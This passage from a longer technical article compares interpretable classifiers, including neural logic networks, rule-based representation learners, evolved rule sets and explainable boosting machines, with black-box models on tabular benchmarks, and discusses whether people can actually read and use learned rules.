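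Suppose that, partway through training, an AND unit has weights of 0.9 on late payment, 0.1 on high debt and −0.8 on savings, with a = 0.9. For an applicant with L = 0.9, D = 0.2 and S = 0.3, the calculation is:

- late payment: 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91
- high debt: 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92
- savings: 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76
- output: 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.92 × 0.76 = 0.57

These weights are hard to read together. The rule probably requires a late payment and no savings, and it might require high debt. Once the weights become 1, 0 and −1, the rule is "late payment AND no savings".

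The probabilities need more caution than the rules. Suppose the lender trains the network to predict default, the first rule has a bias of 0.9, the second has a bias of 0.8, and o is 0.05. For an applicant who meets both rules, the OR unit gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. Like the relaxed OR gate, this formula treats the two rules as independent, although both depend on savings, so the real risk could be much lower. Perreault and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false in most cases, but the amount of computation would grow enormously without it. The problem disappears and the formulas reduce to ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and the biases add no uncertainty (a = 1 and o = 0).

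### From 128 candidate rules to a few

Perreault and colleagues start with 128 rule modules, each containing one AND unit and its own groupings of feature values. For a category such as employment, a module can learn to treat "student or retired" as one condition. For a number such as income, it can combine intervals, such as "below £10,000 or between £20,000 and £30,000". The modules share the cutoffs that define these intervals but otherwise learn fairly independently. Training penalises large weights, which favours short rules, but it also penalises units whose weights are so small they define almost nothing.

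Many of the initial random rules turn out to be useless. Once a rule's bias or all its outgoing weights reach 0, it receives no gradient and stops learning. At the end of each epoch, the software gives these dead rules new random weights and sets their outgoing weights to 0, so the replacements don't immediately change any prediction. The resets improved performance consistently, but only slightly.

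After training, the software simplifies the network:

1. Starting at the output layer and with the largest weights, it sets each weight either to 0 or to 1 or −1 according to its sign, whichever gives the lower error on the training data.
2. It briefly retrains the biases and cutoffs.
3. It removes any weight whose removal doesn't increase the error, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. It resets each rule's bias to the share of the cases covered by the rule that really belong to the class.
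5. It deletes rules that have become redundant because other rules cover the same cases.

The first step scored about 1% better on average than rounding all the weights at once, but it is slow because the software has to recalculate the error on the whole training set for every weight.

Perreault and colleagues merged five trained networks and found four rules that correctly classify all 400 patients in a set of records as having chronic kidney disease or not. One rule is "IF diabetes, THEN chronic kidney disease". It works on these records because every patient in them with diabetes also has kidney disease, but many other people with diabetes don't. A doctor reading the rule could spot this fault at once, but it doesn't show in the perfect score. Perreault and colleagues warn that a perfect score on such a small dataset doesn't prove the rules right.

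### What changes if the rules feed a weighted sum?

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which also has layers of AND and OR units, but its last layer is an ordinary weighted sum. Every rule that applies adds a positive or negative amount to each class's score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

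Much of the RRL's design is meant to make training work. An AND over many inputs multiplies many numbers below 1, so its output and gradient can shrink almost to zero. A hundred factors of 0.9, for example, give 0.00003. The RRL passes the product v through the function 1/(1 − log v), which turns 0.00003 into about 0.09 but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. It also uses gradient grafting, which measures the error of the exact true/false network and sends the gradient of that error back through the smooth version. Training therefore responds to the mistakes of the rules that people will use.

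In a Neural Logic Network, one satisfied rule is normally enough to assign the class, but an RRL sums the weights of its satisfied rules, so other rules can outweigh it. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a six-rule model that predicts whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease. The score for Alzheimer's starts 0.40 ahead. One rule adds 1.04 to that lead if a patient has a high reading on a particular brain scan and a small entorhinal cortex. Two other rules, which both require a large hippocampus, subtract 0.77 each. A patient who meets only these three rules ends up at 0.40 + 1.04 − 0.77 − 0.77 = −0.10, so the model predicts no Alzheimer's. The first rule alone isn't enough to work out this prediction, but checking all six takes only a minute.

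### Eight rules or three hundred?

Perreault and colleagues compared the two designs on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task is to tell whether X has won. Solving this takes eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal, and each rule has three conditions. Both networks classified all the test boards correctly.

| | Neural Logic Network | RRL |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 8.0 | 313.6 |
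| Average conditions per rule | 3.00 | 2.02 |
| Correct rules recovered | 100% | 75% |

A typical RRL rule has only two conditions, too few to describe three Xs in a line. Most rules give only partial evidence of a win, and the network identifies a win by adding this evidence up. Each rule is easy to read, and every hidden unit is an exact AND or OR, but the network as a whole is hard to read because it has so many rules and sums their contributions.

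The comparison doesn't show how much of this is due to the sum itself, because the RRL also had 1,024 logical units, while the other network had 128 rules. Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty on weights removes many of the minor rules, which is how they obtained the six-rule Alzheimer's model. On the kidney data, a merged RRL needed 13 rules, most with a single condition, such as low haemoglobin. That is close to an ordinary scorecard, which many people would find easy to use.

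The IF-THEN form can make a simple idea unreadable. One test dataset describes a balance scale, which tips towards the side where weight times distance is greater. A Neural Logic Network can represent this rule only by listing all 625 possible cases. On census data about income, the networks averaged 69 rules with more than 22 conditions each. The design produces short rules when short rules fit the data, as in the ideal case of tic-tac-toe.

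Even there, the correct rules aren't the only ones that work. In a preliminary test, a network learned the three rows and three columns, but in place of the diagonals it learned the rule that X has won if a diagonal has no O. This is true of every finished game. If O had won, O's line would have crossed that diagonal. If nobody had won, the board would be full, so a diagonal without an O would contain three Xs, and X would have won after all. But the rule also declares X the winner on an empty board. The two networks have the same perfect score and are equally easy to read, yet they can give different answers on unfinished games.

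### When is a neuron exactly an AND or an OR?

Another way to obtain rules is to train fairly ordinary neurons until they become logical operations. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses a logic in which statements can be partly true. In Łukasiewicz logic, x AND y is max(0, x + y − 1), and x OR y is min(1, x + y). A neuron that cuts its total off at 0 and 1 can calculate both exactly, and two such neurons are enough for the lending rule:

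h = L + D, cut off at 1

refuse = h − S, cut off at 0

For a neuron to match a logical operation, every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. An AND also needs a constant of 1 minus the number of positive weights, while an OR needs a constant equal to the number of negative weights. If every neuron meets these conditions, the network is equivalent to a logical formula.

Leandro calls pushing the weights to whole numbers "crystallization". A crystallized network can still fail the second condition. For example, a neuron with three yes/no inputs, weights of 1 and a constant of −1 computes "at least two of the three", which is neither a plain AND nor a plain OR. The software then tries to split the neuron into smaller ones, and if no split matches exactly, it uses the closest formula it can find.

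Leandro tested three training methods on six datasets, with ten runs each. Two of the methods force the weights to whole numbers, so the network always crystallizes. With the third, it crystallized in 39 of 60 runs, from all ten on one dataset to none on another. Leandro reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and reads "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which appears to mean that the body is not octagonal and the jacket is not blue.

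The formula describes the network exactly but captures only part of the rule that defines MONK-3. It is right on 97.2% of the test cases. The full rule also accepts any robot with a green jacket and a sword, but the formula wrongly rejects such robots if they have octagonal bodies. These make up 12 of the 432 test cases, or 2.8%. Leandro attributes the errors to noise in the data, but the missing condition is a better explanation.

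Leandro also presents a five-feature formula for heart disease that is 85% accurate on 61 patients. In the main comparison, the method that produced this formula scored 60% in all ten runs, so the formula must come from another run and is weak evidence of what the method usually achieves.

In Logical Neural Networks, which IBM researchers introduced in 2020, experts write a template for a rule, the software builds a network with that structure, and training adjusts the weights. Leandro points out that the weights stay fractional. A lender who supplied "(late payment or high debt) and no savings" would know what each unit stands for, but might still have to interpret a weight of 0.6 on debt. The network also couldn't learn to use rent payments if the template left them out.

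### Can rules that imitate a network explain it?

Rule networks require a developer to replace the original model. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, instead keep an ordinary trained network and evolve rules that imitate it:

1. Create 100 random sets of IF-THEN rules.
2. Run each set on the available cases and score it by how often it gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.
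3. Combine parts of the better sets and make random changes, such as moving a cutoff or adding a condition.
4. Repeat for 200 generations.

When rules for different classes apply to the same case, their coefficients determine the result, much as in an RRL. A second version of the method also rewards sets for having fewer conditions. On one breast cancer dataset, this reduced the average number of conditions from 38.6 to 1.5.

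For that experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues trained the network on the 80% of patients with the least extreme measurements and held back the rest as a harder test.

| Accuracy | Network | Evolved rules | Short evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients with typical values | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Patients with extreme values | 75.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% |

The rules did much better than the network on the unusual patients, but not always. When the network trained on the middle 95% of patients, it scored 98.7% on the rest, while the short rules scored 93.0%.

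The rules' large advantage over the network makes them less useful as an explanation of it. When the rules and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a gap of 16.6 percentage points in accuracy means that they disagree on at least 16.6% of the unusual patients. Kodavanti and colleagues optimise agreement during evolution but report only accuracy for the finished rules, so the actual rate of disagreement is unknown.

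They also tried evolving rules without the original data, by generating random patients and having the network classify them. These rules were usually less accurate on real patients. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network draws poor decision boundaries where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced those boundaries. If so, these rules may describe the network better than the more accurate ones do.

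Like Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules, evolved rules can match a network most of the time but miss its mistakes. Wang and colleagues also warn that, in their field, rules extracted from a large network can behave so differently from it that they become useless.

Rules that imitate a network can still provide reliable information about it if someone checks each rule. Suppose an evolved rule diagnoses cancer whenever a certain measurement exceeds a cutoff. An auditor can run the network on many patients above the cutoff, or use a verifier to try to prove that the network always diagnoses cancer above it. If the proof succeeds, the rule is true of the network, however the software found it, but it still doesn't show how the network arrives at the diagnosis.

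A hospital could also make diagnoses with the evolved rules instead of the network, and the rules' agreement with the network would then no longer matter. But the hospital might not need the network at all, because rules can be evolved directly from patients' real diagnoses. On the same breast cancer data, short rules evolved this way averaged three conditions and were 95.3% accurate for typical patients and 92.2% for unusual ones.

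## Do logic networks match the accuracy of black boxes?

Logic networks predict about as well as ordinary neural networks on small tables of features, which is where researchers have mostly tested them. They fall behind on tasks with many classes and on tasks where the answer depends on arithmetic rather than a few cutoffs. Their accuracy relative to the best black boxes of 2026 is less clear, because the main studies compared them with older methods.

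### Twenty datasets

Yue and Jha compared their gate network with seven other methods on 20 public datasets, 11 of them medical. For each method and dataset, they ran four experiments with different random seeds. In each experiment, they tried 32 combinations of settings, kept the one that did best in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and checking on the rest), and measured balanced accuracy on test cases.

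The logic network had the best average rank, 2.3 out of 8. An earlier type of gate network with fixed wiring came next at 3.9, followed by random forests at 4.0 and ordinary neural networks at 4.2. Single decision trees came last at 6.1.

Ranks ignore the size of a win. If we average the accuracies instead, the logic network scores 77.9% and the ordinary network 76.9%. The logic network was ahead on 13 datasets, behind on six and level on one. These are some of the results, in percent:

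| Dataset | Classes | Training cases | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network | Logic network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 2 | 3,831 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 292 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 78.7 | 88.0 |
| COMPAS | 2 | 3,958 | 63.7 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 67.6 |
| SatIm | 6 | 4,435 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| HAR | 6 | 7,352 | 70.3 | 75.6 | 90.8 | 87.1 |
| Letter | 26 | 15,000 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 |

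The last three datasets are the only ones with more than three classes, and the logic network did worse than the neural network on all of them. They are also the least like a loan application. SatIm consists of satellite measurements, HAR uses phone sensors to recognise activities such as walking, and Letter uses measurements of a letter's shape to identify it. A single measurement carries little information by itself, so a rule with a few cutoffs uses little information.

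### How strong was the competition?

Trees also did badly on the Letter data, and Yue and Jha suggest that rules may not suit it, but the trees were very small. The average Letter tree stored 101 numbers. If each split needs four (a cutoff, a feature and the positions of two branches), that is about 25 splits, just enough to give each letter one end point. The random forest did even worse than the single tree, although forests normally do well on this dataset. A size limit is reasonable for a tree that people are meant to read, but it makes little sense for a random forest, which isn't meant to be read.

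The ordinary neural networks were also small, with 318 to 20,400 adjustable numbers, well below the average in Carrow and colleagues' tests. This may not have lowered their accuracy much, since about 7,900 were enough to reach 94.7% on Letter. Yue and Jha don't state what sizes the search allowed, so readers can't tell whether it selected small networks over larger ones or had no larger ones to choose from.

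The biggest win over a neural network, a 14-point gap on Stroke, may come largely from the rarity of strokes in the data rather than from better learning. A model trained for plain accuracy on such data learns to predict "no stroke" almost every time. Two of the other methods scored 50.5% and 52.4%, barely above the 50% for giving everyone the same answer, so they must have missed nearly all of the strokes. The neural network's 62.3% suggests that it missed most of them. Developers usually correct this by giving the rare class more weight in training or by lowering the score at which the model predicts a stroke. Yue and Jha don't mention doing either for the neural network. If they didn't, much of the gap could disappear without any change to the network's design.

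Chance also affects the scores, because nine of the datasets have fewer than 600 training cases. The heart failure test set has 75 patients, so one patient changes the score by more than a percentage point. Yue and Jha's experiments with variants of their own method give an idea of how much scores vary by chance. Adding random noise to the choice of gates raised the heart failure score from 68.4% to 76.0%, and pruning the network during training lowered the diabetes score from 88.0% to 80.5%, but neither change made a consistent difference across the 20 datasets. Many of the wins and losses against other methods are smaller than these two changes in score.

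The comparison also leaves out XGBoost and CatBoost, the usual choices for tabular data. Its only boosting method is AdaBoost, which dates from the 1990s. Carrow and colleagues did include XGBoost, and their different logical design roughly matched it.

### Can a neural network teach a logic network?

Suh and Jha try to narrow the accuracy gap between logic networks and ordinary ones by distillation. They train an ordinary network, the teacher, and then train the logic network, the student, both to give the right answers and to imitate the teacher's probabilities. Afterwards they discard the teacher, so predictions come only from logic gates.

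The teacher's probabilities carry information that the labels leave out. Suppose a teacher scores an image of the letter O as 6 for O, 4 for Q and 0 for X. Softmax turns these scores into 88%, 12% and 0.2%. The label is only "O", but the probabilities also show that this O looks rather like a Q and hardly at all like an X. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 before softmax gives 55%, 33% and 12%, which makes the differences among the wrong answers easier to learn from.

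The student minimises

loss = α T² KL(pᵗ ‖ pˢ) + (1 − α) CE

pᵗ and pˢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵗ log(pᵗ/pˢ), which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the correct label without the extra softening. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. Softening shrinks the teacher's part of the gradient by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² restores it. A separate constant scales down the student's rule counts before softmax.

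Suh and Jha reason that this should help because a logic network's training signal starts at its final sum and fades from there, and a label alone provides very little information at that sum.

They report improvements of up to 15 percentage points, but the average gain in their main version was 0.2 points. In that version, the search chooses α and T together with the other settings. This raised accuracy on ten datasets, lowered it on eight and left two unchanged. On the heart failure dataset, accuracy fell by 7 points.

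The 15-point gain comes from another version, which kept the network's structure fixed and tried 25 combinations of α and T with a single random seed. This version raised accuracy on the liver disease data from 59.4% to 74.9%. But two years earlier, Yue and Jha had reported 66.5% for the undistilled design on the same data, and the gain over that figure is about 8 points. On the other 19 datasets, this version's average gain is again about 0.2 points.

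Another version used the teacher only while choosing gates, and a fourth only while choosing wires. If we take the best of the four versions on each test set, the average gain rises to almost 3 points. That overstates the benefit, because the best of four noisy results will usually beat a baseline even if distillation does nothing. Suh and Jha also found no pattern in which values of α and T worked, so a developer would have to search again for every dataset.

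The gap remains on hard tasks. On Letter, the best distilled network reached 75.5% accuracy, while its teacher reached 97.0%. On HAR, the figures were 88.6% and 92.7%.

The teachers' scores should be read cautiously on datasets with a rare class. The results are listed as balanced accuracy, yet the Stroke teacher scores 94.9%, far above the 62.3% that Yue and Jha found for neural networks. In the widely used stroke dataset of this size, about 95% of people had no stroke, so a teacher that predicted no stroke for everyone would have a plain accuracy of about 95%. The teachers' column may therefore contain plain accuracy, in which case some of the remaining gaps are smaller than they look. This would also help explain why Stroke was the only dataset where every distilled version did worse than the undistilled network, since the distilled versions would have learned from a teacher that failed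 to detect strokes.

Distillation may be more useful for saving time. On a larger census dataset, the normal search for good settings took about 13 hours and produced a logic network with 82.64% accuracy. Suh and Jha skipped the search, picked a large network arbitrarily and trained it with a teacher under four combinations of α and T. This took about three hours and produced a network with 82.60% accuracy. The teacher took five minutes to train and reached 85.50%.

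### How do the rule networks score?

Perreault and colleagues tested their Neural Logic Network on eight datasets against the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), XGBoost and optimal decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds):

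F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model labels 100 people as high earners, 70 of them correctly, and there are 140 high earners in all, its precision is 0.7, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.58. These are the results, in percent:

| Dataset | Neural Logic Network | RRL | Optimal diagram | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 83.9 | 99.9 |
| Chess endgames | 99.3 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
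| MONK-2 | 79.2 | 95.3 | 66.7 | 87.9 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Wine | 94.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| Census income | 65.4 | 80.3 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
| Balance scale, numbers | 57.5 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| Balance scale, categories | 53.8 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 66.9 |

The Neural Logic Network is within a point of XGBoost on tic-tac-toe, chess and kidney disease, 4 points behind on wine, and between 5 and 13 points behind on the rest. The gap was expected on the balance scale dataset, which doesn't suit IF-THEN rules.

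The failure on MONK-2 is more worrying, because a logical rule generated the answers. A case is positive when exactly two of its six features have their first value. There are 15 ways to choose the two features, so 15 rules with six conditions each describe the problem perfectly. The network has room for 128 rules and can express all 15, but on average it found only about half of them, so the difficulty lies in training.

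The RRL's lead of almost 10 points over XGBoost on the census data is suspicious. Elhadri and colleagues reported a score of 81.5% for XGBoost on a version of the same data, using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for high earners alone is lower because they are harder to identify. If Perreault and colleagues' table mixes the two kinds of score, the RRL may have no lead. The RRL also needed an average of 2,855 rules to get its result, compared with 69 for the Neural Logic Network.

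Perreault and colleagues also trained a network to detect attacks on computer systems using records of 23 types of attack, then tested it on records that included 16 new types. Its F1 score fell from 99.7% to 81.4%. An older method, which finds logical rules by mathematical optimisation, fell less, from 95.9% to 84.8%. The older method had 37 rules to the network's 24, and the extra rules may have covered some of the new attacks. Readable rules can evidently depend too closely on the training data, much as the pneumonia network did when it was moved to another hospital.

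### Do logic networks beat other readable models?

A lender that wants a readable model has other options, two of which are much better than the small trees in Yue and Jha's comparison.

The first is the explainable boosting machine, a descendant of Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, with the same curves and heat maps. The software learns the curves by cycling through the features. For each feature, it fits a very small tree to the model's remaining errors, using only that feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the score. After thousands of rounds, it adds up all the trees for a feature such as income to get a single curve showing how that feature affects the score. The lending rule needs no heat maps, because late payments, debt and savings can each contribute a fixed number of points. The card rule (flag a purchase when exactly one of the two addresses is foreign) needs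 one because neither feature is useful alone.

The second is the optimal sparse decision tree. An ordinary tree is greedy, meaning that it picks the best first split, then the best split within each branch, and never goes back. On the card rule, a greedy tree can stop before it starts, because neither first split improves anything. An optimal tree instead minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of end points

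over every tree that the problem allows. With λ = 0.01, an extra end point has to correct at least 1% of cases to be worth adding. The software doesn't build each tree. It calculates the best score that a whole family of trees could achieve and discards the family if that is worse than a tree it has already found.

Billa and colleagues tested both, along with other interpretable methods, on 216 real datasets. The task was to predict a number in 137 of these and to choose between two classes in the other 79. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, with up to 50 trials.

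The methods ranked in a clear order at predicting numbers, with explainable boosting machines first. At classification, these machines were slightly better than the rest, and naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, did badly. The results of the other five methods, including logistic regression and both greedy and optimal trees, overlapped too much to rank. The optimal trees were about as accurate as the greedy ones and considerably smaller, but took about a hundred times longer to train.

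Billa and colleagues then tried to predict which model would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size, class balance and class overlap. This worked when the task was to predict a number but failed for classification, so someone choosing a readable classifier has little choice but to try several.

Their benchmark includes no logic networks or black boxes, so it can't show how either would have ranked. They do cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, limited mainly to models that add up curves, as strong evidence against the idea that interpretable models must be less accurate.

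Perreault and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, testing the Neural Logic Network against optimal diagrams. The network scored higher on seven of the eight datasets, but sometimes by very little and with many more rules. On the kidney disease dataset, the diagrams scored 97.7% with three rules on average, and the network scored 98.1% with about seven. On the wine dataset, the diagrams were more accurate with four rules than the network was with 29.

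XNNTab, Elhadri and colleagues' network with rules attached to its hidden units, keeps more of a neural network's accuracy. On the seven datasets they tested, it roughly matched or beat the ordinary network it was built on, and it clearly beat logistic regression and decision trees on most of them. It fell well short of XGBoost on the largest dataset, which has 581,012 records of forest cover, with a macro F1 score of 87.8% against 94.2%. The comparison with readable models didn't include an explainable boosting machine. The rules only label the hidden units, so they might predict less accurately by themselves.

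### How good are the best black boxes now?

For many years, the leading method for tabular data was gradient boosting, the family that includes XGBoost and CatBoost. By 2026, tabular foundation models had overtaken it on several benchmarks. These are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, typically synthetic ones. A lender, for example, can supply its past loans together with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome immediately, without training on that lender's data.

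*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares two foundation models with boosting and with readable models on several benchmark collections. The results below show accuracy, in percent, on 38 datasets from TabArena, a widely used benchmark for tabular data, and 181 from TALENT, another collection.

| Model | TabArena-Lite | TALENT |
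|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| TICL³ (readable final step) | 87.7 | 81.7 |
| CatBoost | 86.6 | 79.9 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 86.5 | 77.9 |
| Logistic regression | 80.6 | 73.8 |

On TabArena-Lite, the explainable boosting machine is almost level with CatBoost and 1.5 points behind the foundation models. On TALENT, it is 2 points behind CatBoost and 5 behind the best foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues capped the training data at 1,600 cases, so the ranking could differ for a lender with a million loans. They did not test a logic network.

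TICL³ is their own attempt to combine a foundation model with a readable prediction. It first fits one weighted sum of the features to the foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find the most similar past cases, and fits a second weighted sum to the first sum's errors on those cases. Adding the two sums gives the formula used to make the prediction for that case.

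An applicant could check the arithmetic but couldn't see why the formula has those weights. The foundation model chose the similar cases, and a feature with a weight of zero may have influenced that choice. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was 76.1% accurate and the individual corrections raised this to 89.9%, so much of the accuracy depends on the part that people can't read. On four artificial problems where the researchers knew which features determined each label, LIME explanations of the original foundation model identified those features more accurately than TICL³'s weights did.

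*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) explains predictions through past cases instead of features. Its method, KernelICL, replaces a foundation model's last step with a weighted average of past outcomes. If similar past borrowers who defaulted account for 70% of the weight, the predicted risk of default is 70%. KernelICL was 82.9% accurate on 55 datasets, compared with 83.3% for the best version of the original model.

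A lender could show an applicant those past cases, but at that accuracy there are far too many to read. The weight was spread about as widely as if 29% of the training cases had counted equally, or about 290 of 1,000 past loans. With only the five most similar cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%. That is a modest loss of accuracy for an explanation short enough to read, although showing applicants five similar people doesn't tell them which features made them similar.

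### Why do simple models so often keep up?

Rudin's explanation starts from the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that fit the same data about equally well. If this set is large, it probably contains many kinds of model, at least one of which is likely to be simple. A developer who looks for a simple model should therefore often find one about as accurate as the black box.

Noise makes the set large, as the lending features show. Three yes/no features give eight types of applicant and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose all eight types are equally common, and 60% of applicants in each type the lending rule refuses would default, compared with 40% in each of the other types. The lending rule is then right 60% of the time, the best any rule can do with these features. Changing the decision for one type lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points for an eighth of applicants, or 2.5 points overall.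 A lender that tolerates a 5-point drop in accuracy can change up to two decisions, so it has 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 rules to choose from. One of them is "refuse anyone without savings", which differs from the lending rule for one type of applicant and is right 57.5% of the time.

If the outcomes are almost certain, with default rates of 95% and 5%, the lending rule is right 95% of the time, and each changed decision lowers accuracy by 11.25 points. So no other rule comes within 5 points of the best, and the savings rule's accuracy drops to 83.75%.

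Predicting whether someone will reoffend is much more like the noisy case. In Yue and Jha's results for COMPAS, all eight methods scored between 62.5% and 68.1%. AdaBoost scored highest, half a point above the logic network. The average decision tree was within 5 points of the best score with only about two comparisons per prediction. With 1,320 people in the test set, a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The logic network matches the neural network here, but so do almost all the other methods, which makes COMPAS weak evidence for the logical design in particular.

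Letter is close to the opposite case. People can nearly always agree on which letter they are looking at, so there is little noise, and the methods' scores ranged from 33.6% to 94.9%. Debt and savings are each informative about a borrower, but identifying a letter requires combining many measurements of its shape. A simple model can't do this, which also gives a black box more room to improve on it.

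Even with little noise and meaningful features, a simple model works only if its form suits the problem. "Weight times distance" solves the balance scale in one line of arithmetic, but a network restricted to AND and OR can't use it. Even when a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. The Neural Logic Network missed half of the MONK-2 rules, and Billa and colleagues' software took about a hundred times longer to guarantee the best small tree than it takes to grow an ordinary one.

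How much accuracy loss is acceptable depends on the decision. For a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, a drop of one percentage point means 1,000 more wrong predictions. Nobody can yet predict which classifier will suit a dataset, so the lender would have to train a boosting machine, a small tree, a logic network and a black box on its own past loans to find out whether a readable model is a point less accurate than the black box.

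## Can people read and use the logic that is learned?

Giving up even a point of accuracy for a model meant to be readable makes sense only if people can read it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) says rule-based designs have "clear, human-understandable inference logics". Researchers usually support such claims by printing a learned formula or diagram and letting readers judge whether it is clear.

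### Every neural network is already a logic circuit

Digital chips consist of logic gates, which *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) calls "the fundamental building blocks of digital computation". An ordinary neural network running on such a chip is therefore already a logic circuit. Its weights are strings of bits, and gates carry out every addition and multiplication. In principle, someone could write out the whole network as a very long formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs that gives exactly the same answers.

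Yue and Jha's figures indicate how long such a formula might be. For a dataset that divides patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, into three classes, they count about a million basic gate operations per prediction for the ordinary network and about 6,000 for their own logic network. The million-gate formula would be exact, need no post-hoc explanation, and consist of precisely defined gates. But nobody could follow it, so it would be as much of a black box as the original network.

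So logical form alone doesn't make a model readable. Size matters more, because a person can take in a few rules but not thousands. The inputs also have to mean something to the reader. A loan officer can say whether "late payment and no savings", which is an AND gate, is a sensible ground for refusal. The officer couldn't judge a typical gate in the chip's circuit, which might combine the fifth bit of one product with a carry from another.

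Gates a few layers up are hard to interpret even when the inputs are meaningful. For example, a gate might output 1 when exactly one of "late payment or high debt" and "savings or high income" is true. Its definition is clear, but it's hard to say what the gate is for.

Small formulas usually leave something out. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) describes converting a whole attention network, the type behind modern language models, into a logic circuit that runs in its place. A small circuit can't compute everything the large network does, so the method fits the circuit only to training examples that the network classified correctly. The circuit is easier to read partly because it computes less, and it may be a poor guide to the original network's mistakes.

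### How much must a reader of the liver network follow?

Yue and Jha publish a diagram of one of their cirrhosis networks. It uses ten of the 15 available features, six of them numbers and four of them categories. To work out a prediction by hand, a reader has to:

1. compare the six numbers with their cutoffs and check the four categories;
2. pass the yes/no answers through the gates;
3. note which rules apply, and multiply each by its strength;
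4. add up the points for each of the three classes and pick the highest total.

A patient reader could do this by hand, but Billa and colleagues set a higher standard for simulatability, requiring that a person can reasonably inspect the entire model at once. Ten yes/no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and some features may need more than one cutoff.

The diagram's balanced accuracy is 59.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three classes, so a doctor who followed every step would still often reach the wrong answer. Each of the three networks that Yue and Jha draw also scores above the method's average on the same data. The other two predict heart failure (70.5%, against an average of 68.4%) and liver disease (72.5%, against 66.5%).

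These are the averages for cirrhosis:

| | Decision tree | Logic network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50.7% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| Operations per prediction | 3 | 120 | about 1,700 |
| Stored numbers | 24 | 298 | 880 |

Each operation counted here is a whole step, such as a comparison or an addition, rather than one of the basic gates inside it. By this count, the logic network is much closer than the ordinary network to something a person could follow, but the tree is far closer still. The tree's 24 numbers amount to about six splits, and each patient's prediction uses three of them. The logic network scores 3.3 points higher than the tree, but each test set has only 68 patients, so one patient changes the score by about 1.5 points. A clinic that cared about reading the model could reasonably choose the tree.

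### Do clear models help people make better decisions?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied this question in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights, and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

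People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, although on typical apartments participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's prediction. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Showing people the inside of a model can evidently make it harder to predict if there is too much to look at.

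The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it, because each bathroom added $350,000 whatever the number of bedrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices cut to a tenth.

In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants received a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The warning improved their estimates, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy with the weights had overlooked the strange apartment.

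However, the researchers could design this trap because they could read the model's weights and see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone who studies a model at leisure, like the doctors in the pneumonia project, can find faults that a person using it case by case will miss. The experiments also tested members of the public with a weighted sum, and the researchers caution that experts or rule-based models might give different results.

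### How complicated can a set of rules be?

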